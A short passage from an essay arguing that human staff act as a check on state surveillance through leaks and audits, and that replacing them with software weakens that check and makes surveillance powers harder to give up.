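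The people who run surveillance systems can also expose them. Snowden could reveal the NSA's collection of phone records because the agency needed contractors to run its computers. A system with fewer staff has fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist. Computers do keep better records than officers with notebooks, and an audit of the plate-reader system in central Ohio led to a month's suspension for a sheriff's deputy. But that audit worked by showing which person had made a search, and such an audit would be less useful where software had decided by itself whom to look for.

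In all these cases, the state was watching citizens, and officials still decided how to use what they learned. Abolishing identity cards in 1952 meant closing an office and dismissing clerks. No government in the table had to rebuild a workforce before it could give up a surveillance power, but a police force that had replaced its dispatchers with software would have to do so before it could stop using the software.
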